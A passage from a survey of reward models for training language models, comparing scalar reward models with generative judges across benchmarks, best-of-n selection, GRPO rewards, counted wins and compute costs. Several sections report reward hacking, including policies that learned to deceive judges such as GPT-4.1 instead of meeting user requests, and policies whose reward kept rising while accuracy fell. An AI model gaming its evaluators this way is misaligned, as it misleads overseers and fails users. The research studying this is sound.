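Acceptance and citations are rough measures of an idea's quality, since they also reflect how well the researchers carried it out. In a check of 200 cases, people's judgement of the idea alone agreed with the paper's outcome 84.5% of the time. The team didn't train a generative judge on the same pairs, so the result shows that training data from the right field helps, but not that a scalar head makes better use of it.

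### When reasoning helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same prompts and no training as judges. They ran every RewardBench pair in both orders. They also gave the answer-only judge a rubric for each kind of task. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Part of RewardBench | Answer-only | Answer-only with rubric | Thinking |
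|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the average by about 10.5 points. Most of the gain came from hard chat and from the maths and code in the reasoning part, where a judge can find a mistake by working through the response. On safety, the rubric helped more. It spelled out what a proper refusal contains and penalized refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out a developer's policy on refusals by thinking longer.

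The benefits also depend on model size. With 0.6 billion parameters, the thinking judge was right on only 47% of the hard chat pairs, and the safety rubric lowered accuracy from 48% to 44%. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the much bigger models that developers often use as judges.

Wu and colleagues tested reasoning in a judge that they had trained to work in both modes. It can name the better response in its first token, or reason first if the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version scored as follows:

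| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Reasoning first | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Both rows use the same weights, so size and base model can't explain the difference. The last stage of training rewarded only the reasoning mode, but it changed the immediate verdicts' scores by less than a point. The immediate verdicts also come from a pairwise judge, so the table doesn't compare reasoning with a scalar head.

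The team compared released models on RM-Bench, which sorts its cases by difficulty. In the easy cases, the better response also has the more polished style, and in the hard cases the worse one does. Discriminative models did better on the easy cases and generative judges on the hard ones. One would expect this if the discriminative models relied more on style. But the models also had different training data, which may explain the difference.

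Reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues also trained judges to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1 before choosing a story. These judges were 72% accurate, compared with 78% for the answer-only judge, and larger versions reached only 74%. They may have learned to write plausible criticism that had little to do with what readers liked. They were trained only by imitation, and reinforcement learning might give a different result.

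On the research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B scored almost the same on pairs, at 80.6% and 81.3%. The two versions are separately released models, so this comparison is looser than one between two modes of the same model. Still, together with the fiction results, it suggests that reasoning helps most when the judge can check the reason one response is better.

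### Rewording and other perturbations

A reward model that does well on clean test pairs can still rank the responses differently when the prompt contains typing errors. *Reward Auditor* tested 26 reward models on altered versions of RM-Bench. Five of the ten alterations change the prompt by adding quotation marks around the key request, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant link, or typing errors. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, making the layout more structured, translating the text, or both translating and structuring it.

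The test measures confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the labelled winner, so it can detect a change even when the verdict stays the same. For each model and alteration, the researchers divided the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. For example, an average drop of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.3. They then checked whether each drop could be due to chance, correcting for the number of tests.

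According to the paper, 21 of the 26 models failed on the chat questions. Changes to the responses lowered performance more than changes to the prompt, and synonyms and translation lowered it most. Models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

The paper includes only three generative judges, all general models prompted to judge but not trained for it. For translation, their effect sizes were between 0.14 and 0.24, compared with 0.43 to 0.74 for the discriminative models with about 8 billion parameters. Size could explain much of this gap, since two of the three judges had at least 70 billion parameters, and the discriminative models that showed no significant drop at all had 27 or 34 billion.

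Qwen3-8B allows a fairer comparison, because it appears both as a prompted judge and as the base of a Skywork reward model:

| Alteration | Prompted Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Translation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Added length | 0.21 | no significant drop |
| More structure | 0.17 | no significant drop |
| Irrelevant username | 0.15 | no significant drop |

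The judge had more weaknesses than the discriminative model, but they were smaller. This comparison covers only one pair of models on 129 chat questions, so it may not generalize. A high benchmark score does not rule out such weaknesses. The Llama-based Skywork model, which leads the table of released models on RM-Bench, had significant drops for six of the ten alterations.

Reasoning seems to make a judge less easily swayed by misleading cues. Jayarao and colleagues added such cues to a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge kept its verdict. Reasoning raised consistency from 87% to 92% when the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, and from 74% to 83% when another model padded the worse response with extra words. Even with reasoning, padding changed more verdicts than any other cue.

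### Responses from newer models

A judge learns from the responses of existing models but may have to assess those of later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On a single attempt at olympiad-style maths problems, the weaker models were correct 17 to 26% of the time and the stronger models 42 to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed just by recognizing which response came from the better model.

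The team trained judges from three base models with three training methods. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the correct solution in both orders. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to catch. But training on the stronger group's solutions instead improved accuracy on the same pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was at least part of the problem.

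Judges trained on newer responses did fairly well on older ones, scoring from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older responses. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer responses gave more balanced results than training on either group alone. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the responses came from the same group of models.

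The models in the two groups came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so a gap of less than a year was enough to reduce accuracy. Discriminative models probably lose accuracy over time too, but the study tested only generative judges, so it can't show which kind loses accuracy faster.

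## Experiments that select answers or train models with the reward model

Tests on fixed pairs use responses collected in advance. Other experiments use the reward model as intended, either to select answers or to train a policy.

### Choosing the best of n answers

On problems with a right answer, generative judges usually select better than discriminative models built on the same base model. Liu, Xu and colleagues collected results from two teams that made this comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested the thinking judge from *Generative Verifiers*, and Khalifa and colleagues tested a judge that checks every step in writing. The percentages show how often the selected answer was correct, and "new" marks subjects outside the reward models' training data:

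| Team | Problems | n | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 16 | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Zhang | Competition maths (new) | 32 | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Zhang | General knowledge (new) | 32 | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Khalifa | Competition maths | 32 | 80% | 87% |
| Khalifa | AIME 2024, a harder maths exam | 8 | 30% | 33% |
| Khalifa | Graduate-level physics (new) | 32 | 64% | 73% |
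| Khalifa | Programming (new) | 32 | 62% | 66% |

On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers fell by about a quarter, from 9.0% to 6.6%. Some of the other gaps are less certain. Most of these figures are the survey's readings of published graphs, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a three-point gap there amounts to one problem. Both teams also presented the generative method as their own contribution.

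Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each reasoning step and then combines the scores, for instance by taking the lowest. Either type can be discriminative or generative, so the team trained all four combinations from the same base models.

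Earlier work on maths had favoured step-by-step scoring. In one comparison that the survey lists, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. An outcome scorer picked a correct solution 72.4% of the time, and a step-by-step scorer did so 78.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues also found that the discriminative step-by-step scorer did better than the discriminative outcome scorer in maths, and that both generative scorers did better than either.

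The results were different on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The generative outcome scorer was the best overall, the two discriminative scorers were about equally good, and the generative step-by-step scorer was the worst of the four. This pattern held for three base models.

Step-by-step scoring has trouble with long solutions. Suppose a scorer recognizes each correct step 98% of the time, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if any step fails. It accepts a correct 5-step solution about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a correct 30-step solution only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). It also rejects solutions that recover from a mistake. In a set of maths solutions with human labels for every step, 15.3% contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, and step-by-step scorers did especially badly on these.

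Outcome scorers could in theory do well on such solutions by memorizing answers and ignoring the reasoning. To check, the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The scorers then performed much worse, so they had been using the reasoning.

The generative step-by-step scorer's training data also put it at a disadvantage. A language model wrote the example checks, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A step-by-step check had to match on every step up to the first error, which is difficult for long solutions, especially when the labels come from another language model and are noisy. The filter left 94,156 examples for step-by-step scoring and 171,780 for outcome scoring, and it removed long solutions disproportionately. Across the 14 subjects, the generative step-by-step scorer's gain over a majority vote among the candidate answers shrank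 as solutions got longer (a correlation of −0.61), while the correlation for the discriminative step-by-step scorer was close to zero.

Generative scorers also needed less varied training data. When the team trained a separate scorer for each subject instead of one for all 14, the discriminative scorers got much worse and the generative ones only slightly worse. This agrees with the tests on fixed pairs, where generative judges did better on unfamiliar material.

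The generative scorers used far more computation, since they averaged ten written checks per solution. The generative outcome scorer took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than a hundred times as long as the discriminative outcome scorer. All four scorers learned only from supervised examples, so the results may not apply to judges trained by reinforcement learning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues examined how well a scorer's accuracy on a fixed test predicts how well it selects solutions. They compared six discriminative step-by-step scorers on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in maths solutions, and then used the same scorers to select solutions or guide a search for them. Skywork-PRM-7B got middling scores on ProcessBench but came first in four of the six selection and search tests.

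### Group-relative advantages

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning uses the distances between scores. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / s.

Here r_i is the score of response i, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and A_i is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

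Discriminative scores suit this formula. Subtracting the mean removes each prompt's arbitrary constant c(x), and dividing by s removes differences in scale. A thinking judge is a worse fit because its token probabilities crowd toward 0 and 1. Four invented responses show the effect:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
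| Their advantages | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| Crowded scores | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Their advantages | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Nearly equal scores | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Their advantages | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

With crowded scores, the policy can't learn which of the first three responses is best. The nearly equal scores are worse because dividing by a tiny s magnifies a gap of a thousandth, which is probably noise, until response 4 gets the same penalty as a terrible response. If all four scores are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

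*RRC* measured how often a pointwise thinking judge gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The judge was trained on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. Of its probabilities, 42% were below 0.1, 46% were above 0.9, and 12% were in between.

### Rewards from counted wins

For its main experiments, *RRC* trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples and used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The reward models' training was closely but not perfectly matched, because the generative model also learned from the explanations people wrote for their choices.

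At first the researchers used token probabilities as rewards. The policy wrote a reference response by always choosing its most likely next token, and another response's reward was the probability that the judge preferred it to this reference. With these rewards, the generative judge's advantage in ranking largely disappeared. AlpacaEval2 uses a language model to compare the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The policy's win rate on this benchmark was 31.4% when trained with the 3-billion-parameter generative judge and 30.5% when trained with the discriminative model of the same size.

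*RRC* explains this as a mismatch between what the judge learned to do, which is compare, and what the algorithm requires, which is a score. It lists two properties that rewards should have:

- **Order preservation:** if one response is better than another, it gets a higher reward.
- **Margin awareness:** the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality.

If both hold, the rewards equal the true qualities up to a shift and a change of scale. The shift and scale cancel in the advantage formula, so the policy gets the same advantages as it would from the true qualities.

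The proposed solution is to ask the judge only for verdicts and count wins. In one version, every response in the group is compared with every other, and its reward is its number of wins times a constant. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons. In the other version, each response is compared with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses that a reference model wrote before training. The anchors don't improve along with the policy, so a given number of wins means the same thing throughout training. This version needs fewer comparisons only if there are few anchors. With eight responses and eight anchors, as in the main experiments, the judge makes 64 comparisons.

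When responses play each other, counted wins preserve the order only if the verdicts contain no cycles. *RRC* therefore has the judge vote several times on each pair and looks for the ranking that overrules the fewest votes, an approach known as the Kemeny rule. Finding the best ranking exactly can take a long time, so a program uses a shortcut. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three responses:

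| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 8 to 0 for A |
| B against C | 6 to 2 for B |
| C against A | 5 to 3 for C |

The program starts with the most lopsided result and ranks A above B. It then ranks B above C, which puts A above C as well. The narrow vote for C over A would complete a cycle, so the program discards it. The ranking A, B, C overrules no votes between A and B, two between B and C, and five between A and C. Every other ranking overrules more than these seven. Without this repair, the win rate on AlpacaEval2 fell by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

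Counting wins within the group gives little information about how much better one response is than another. Once the program has ranked eight responses, the best always has seven wins, the next six, and so on down to zero. The advantages are therefore the same whether the eight responses are nearly identical or range from excellent to terrible. Counting wins against anchors avoids this problem, because two similar responses will usually beat about the same number of anchors.

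The next table gives the results for a policy that reasons before it responds. WildBench tests requests from real users, and MATH-500 consists of maths problems with known answers. The last two columns use the 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B | AlpacaEval2, 8B | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability, after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
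| Judge's probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 37.5 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Changing the reward from the judge's probability to wins against anchors with eight votes raised the AlpacaEval2 result from 35.8% to 41.3%. Language models grade both AlpacaEval2 and WildBench, so policies trained by a judge might do well on both tests just by producing responses that judges in general score highly. But MATH-500 has an answer key, and the result there rose from 41.2% to 48.6%.

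More computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the probability method reached only 30.1% on AlpacaEval2 even when it averaged as many judge calls as counting wins used, while counting wins within the group reached 36.4%. Crowded probabilities can't be the whole explanation either, because removing the judge's reasoning should have made its probabilities more graded but changed the AlpacaEval2 results by only about a point. Comparing each response with several others, instead of a single reference, may matter more.

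The experiments lack a useful control, which would rank the discriminative model's scores in the same way and reward each response by its position. Without it, we can't tell whether some of the gain comes from evenly spaced rewards rather than from the judge.

### Answer-only and thinking judges as trainers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that, for story writing, the judge that was more accurate on fixed pairs of responses usually didn't train the better policy.

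The researchers first trained a reference judge, an answer-only model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from *LitBench*. On held-out pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The reference judge then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges by supervised learning on verdicts, and the thinking judges by GRPO with a reward for each correct verdict. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

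Each judge then trained a policy with online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts favored different stories, a program dropped the pair. Otherwise the policy learned from it with the usual DPO loss. This method needs only a winner for each pair, so crowded probabilities can't put the thinking judges at a disadvantage.

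On fixed pairs, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges at every size. To compare the policies, the team had the reference judge compare their stories throughout training and converted the results to Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with an answer-only judge than with a thinking judge:

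| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the difference excludes zero. Its average lead was 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each policy's five best ratings instead of taking the single best gave the same seven wins, with an average lead of 107 points. Policies trained by answer-only judges also lost fewer points between their best rating and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for policies trained by thinking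 judges.

Larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the best rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The pattern was less regular for thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge (1507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1451).

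More training could make a thinking judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Two judges with the same error rate can affect a policy very differently, because what the policy learns depends on which pairs they get wrong. The pairs judged during training also come from the policy itself, so they change as it learns.

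The answer-only and thinking judges also differed in training method, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning made the judges less effective for training. The cause could be the difference between supervised training and GRPO. The reference judge is also a learned, answer-only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the smaller answer-only judges. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons and would probably be wider if they included variation across repeated training runs.

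Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies. It chose the story from the policy with the answer-only judge 42 times, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). That included 17 of 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. These results are inconclusive, and no people judged the stories. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy with an answer-only judge began with the same line.

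Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result on general requests. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before grading. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its grades from 0 to 9, then used these judges to train policies by GRPO, with the probability-weighted average grade as the reward. The trained thinking and answer-only judges agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree on fixed responses. But policies trained with answer-only judges soon received higher rewards from those judges and lower grades from the reference judge, while policies trained with thinking judges eventually got very high grades from the reference judge. By this measure, one thinking judge with 4 billion parameters produced a better policy than an answer-only judge with 14 billion.

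The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. One is whether the reference judge reasoned before answering. It answered immediately in Raychev's experiment and reasoned first in the other, and in each case the smaller judges that did best worked the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained their thinking judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning before GRPO. When they skipped this step and used GRPO alone, as Raychev's team did, the thinking judges lost their advantage. A thinking judge may therefore train a policy well by a reference judge's standards mainly when it has learned to reason like that judge.

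However, when the researchers read the responses that the reference judge had graded highly, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

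### Over-optimization against each kind

Over-optimization affects both discriminative and generative reward models. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in summarization policies trained with a scalar reward model, and Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking with both discriminative and generative reward models, though on different tasks. They compared the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. The gradient penalty steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response would change the score a lot. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the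 reward model.

With a scalar reward model, they trained policies on general instructions and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses with reference responses. With a generative judge, they trained policies on GSM8K and checked the answers with a program. These are the results for policies with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Scalar reward model: win rate | Generative judge: correct answers |
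|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| Usual penalty | 27.6% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 67.8% |

The policy collapsed to 1.9% even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only needed to grade the response against it. When a program supplied the reward instead, the policy reached 72.9% without any penalty. The table doesn't show that generative judges are easier to exploit than scalar models, because the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters and the team stopped the runs with the scalar model early, based on their win rates during training.

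A stronger judge can fail in the same way, but more slowly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. When the judge saw only the policy's solution, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with an answer checker. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with whether the answers were correct. On tasks without an answer key, a developer would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

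Raychev's experiment contains a similar case. A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a thinking judge of the same size. Its rating from the reference judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972. At that point, the reference judge's rating was slightly higher, at 542, for a policy trained with a Qwen3 model in thinking mode that had not been trained as a judge.

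The evidence doesn't show whether discriminative or generative reward models are more resistant to over-optimization. The experiments by Raychev, Liu and Yu's team, and Kenton and colleagues have no scalar reward model for comparison, and Ackermann and colleagues used the two kinds on different tasks. *RRC* has a matched scalar baseline, but it saved each policy every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on a validation set, so a decline later in training wouldn't appear in its results.

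## What model builders use, and what it costs

These experiments don't settle which kind of reward model trains better policies, but developers still have to choose one. InstructGPT and ChatGLM both used discriminative models to score open-ended responses. DeepSeek has since moved to generative judges, according to its technical reports.

### DeepSeek's reward models

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had the model judge responses to open-ended questions several times and combined the judgments by vote. It used the result, which it called "self-feedback", in training.

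*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned mostly from rewards given by programs that checked its answers in maths, coding and logic. For general requests, the team used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with each request assigned to one. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer training against them "may lead to reward hacking". For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, the team relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

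By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had given generative judges a larger role. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), programs still scored reasoning and tool-use tasks, but general tasks used "a generative reward model where each prompt has its own rubrics for evaluation". DeepSeek also used rubrics and a generative judge to score some answers based on web searches, which it wanted to be helpful as well as factually correct. It trained the model on all these tasks in a single stage of reinforcement learning that lasted thousands of steps. DeepSeek may therefore have become less worried about reward hacking, although it had changed much else since R1.

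*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself scores responses under a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to respond. DeepSeek uses this method to train specialist models for different subjects, then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them.

When the policy is also the judge, the judge improves along with the policy, which may prevent the loss of accuracy that Singh and colleagues found when judges trained on older responses assessed newer ones. DeepSeek also reports needing only a small set of human annotations. But a policy that misses a mistake while writing may also miss it while judging. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" and the performance "superior", but its description of the method includes neither a comparison with a scalar model nor the number of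 annotations.

*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics as rewards, to train a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Each question has its own weighted criteria, and a judge scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. Concrete criteria are meant to leave less room for the judge's biases and make scores more consistent between runs.

These reports show that generative judges can work for training large released models. They don't show what most laboratories use, and they aren't evidence that generative judges are more accurate. A developer might choose one because it needs fewer labels or because a rubric is easier to change than a training set.

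### Counting the cost

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to one prompt. A scalar model needs 16 forward passes to score them. A pairwise judge needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 if it compares each pair in both orders.

Each comparison also costs more than a scalar score, because the judge has to read two responses and may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it needs another pass for every token it writes. The next table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens, responses of 400 tokens and reasoning of 300 tokens, and leaves out the judge's instructions and the few tokens of a verdict that follows reasoning:

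| Method | Judgments | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 16 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Pointwise thinking judge | 16 | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Six criteria, one answer-only call for each | 96 | 48,000 | 96 |
| All pairs in both orders, answer-only | 240 | 216,000 | 240 |
| All pairs in both orders, thinking | 240 | 216,000 | 72,000 |

Doubling the number of responses doubles the compute needed for the first three methods and roughly quadruples it for the last two. Comparing responses with a few fixed anchors instead of with each other avoids the quadrupling.

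Sixteen responses per question is a realistic number, since *DeepSeek-R1* sampled that many for each of 32 questions at every step of its first stage of reinforcement learning. A scalar model could score the responses from one step in 512 passes. A thinking judge that compared every pair of responses to the same question in both orders would make 7,680 judgments per step and write about 2.3 million tokens.

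Wu and colleagues timed their own judge, which can either answer immediately or reason first. With 8 billion parameters, the judge took 0.117 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one, about 230 times as long. A server that handles many judgments at once would use its hardware more efficiently while generating text, so the difference in cost is probably smaller than the difference in waiting time.

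### Reasoning only when needed

Many pairs are easy, and a judge that reasons about all of them wastes most of that computation. Several teams have therefore combined a cheap method with an expensive one and added a rule for switching between them. Wu's team looks at the probabilities behind the immediate verdict. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, check whether several short answers agree. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, estimate how unfamiliar a pair is to a reward model and send unfamiliar pairs to a much larger judge. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the time saved is relative to using the expensive method every time:

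| Design | Test | Cheap method only | Combination | Expensive method only | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Average of three benchmarks | 77.6 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 27% |
| Xue and colleagues, 14B | MATH | – | 78.4 | 75.2 | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B with DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | 87.3 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B with DeepSeek-R1 | RM-Bench | 68.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 47% |

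After Wu's judge gives its immediate verdict, a program calculates two measures of confidence, and the judge reasons only if both are below their thresholds. The first measure is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", so probabilities of 0.52 and 0.41 give 0.11. The second is the average of −log p over the 20 most likely other tokens, which is low when tokens that aren't verdicts have a lot of the probability. The team set each threshold at the measure's average for training pairs that the judge got right. The prompts for the two modes differ by one added word, so the program can reuse most of the computation from the immediate verdict.

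The judge stopped at its immediate verdict, without reasoning, in 5,687 of 14,632 cases (39%). It was wrong in 214 of those cases, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the errors. Compared with always reasoning, this approach used 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, because most of its pairs are hard.

Reasoning sometimes made the verdict worse. On JudgeBench, the immediate verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong in 18% of cases, while the reverse was true in 26%. A program that always picked the right verdict when the two disagreed would reach 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for the actual combination. Much of that gap probably can't be closed, because an immediate verdict between two options is often right by luck.

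Xue's model first produces five short answers in parallel, with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several longer pieces of reasoning, and a small discriminative model scores them and picks the best. On the MATH set of competition problems, 58% needed no written reasoning.

The savings in the table compare the full system with a version that always reasons. Average time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, and computation fell by 33%. The paper's text reports reductions of 62% and 49%, which its own measurements don't support. Replacing the discriminative scorer with a majority vote lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 72.8%, so the scorer contributed more to accuracy than the switching rule did. The rule also misses any mistake that all five short answers share.

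**Unfamiliar pairs.** Xu's team started with a reward model that takes both responses together and outputs one number for the difference in quality. They chose this design partly because ordinary scalar scores contain an arbitrary constant c(x), so when several models score a response differently, their constants may simply differ.

The team distinguished two reasons for uncertainty. People may disagree about which response is better, which a stronger judge can't help much with, or the pair may be unlike the training data, where a stronger judge might be more accurate. Their model estimates the second kind of uncertainty from how far the pair's hidden vector is from those of the training pairs. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which can choose either response or declare a tie.

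The reward model was trained on only 6,766 pairs, so sending pairs to R1 could improve accuracy a lot. To test whether the uncertainty estimate was useful, the researchers also sent R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On RM-Bench, with 44% of pairs sent, accuracy was 81.9% with the uncertainty rule and 77.1% with random choice. The uncertain pairs took R1 longer, which suggests that they were harder, but the rule was also more accurate when the total time was about equal. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random choice reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

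These times don't measure the full cost. R1 ran on remote hardware that accepted 200 requests a minute, and that limit accounts for about 15 of the nearly 19 minutes R1 needed for all of RewardBench. A developer who pays for each call can better estimate the savings from the share of calls avoided, which was 57% on RewardBench and 56% on RM-Bench.

The team then trained policies with the combination. Their algorithm sets a response's advantage to its average difference in score from the other responses in its group. If the differences from three other responses are 2.0, 0.5 and −0.4, the advantage is 0.7. The reward model supplies most of the differences. For pairs that go to R1, the program turns a win into a large fixed difference and a tie into zero. If a win is treated as 99% certain, the difference would be log(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, regardless of how much better the response was.

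The policies improved only slightly. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged about the same share at random. The team didn't report results for a policy trained with R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how much more a stronger judge could have added.

### Scoring a rubric without writing text

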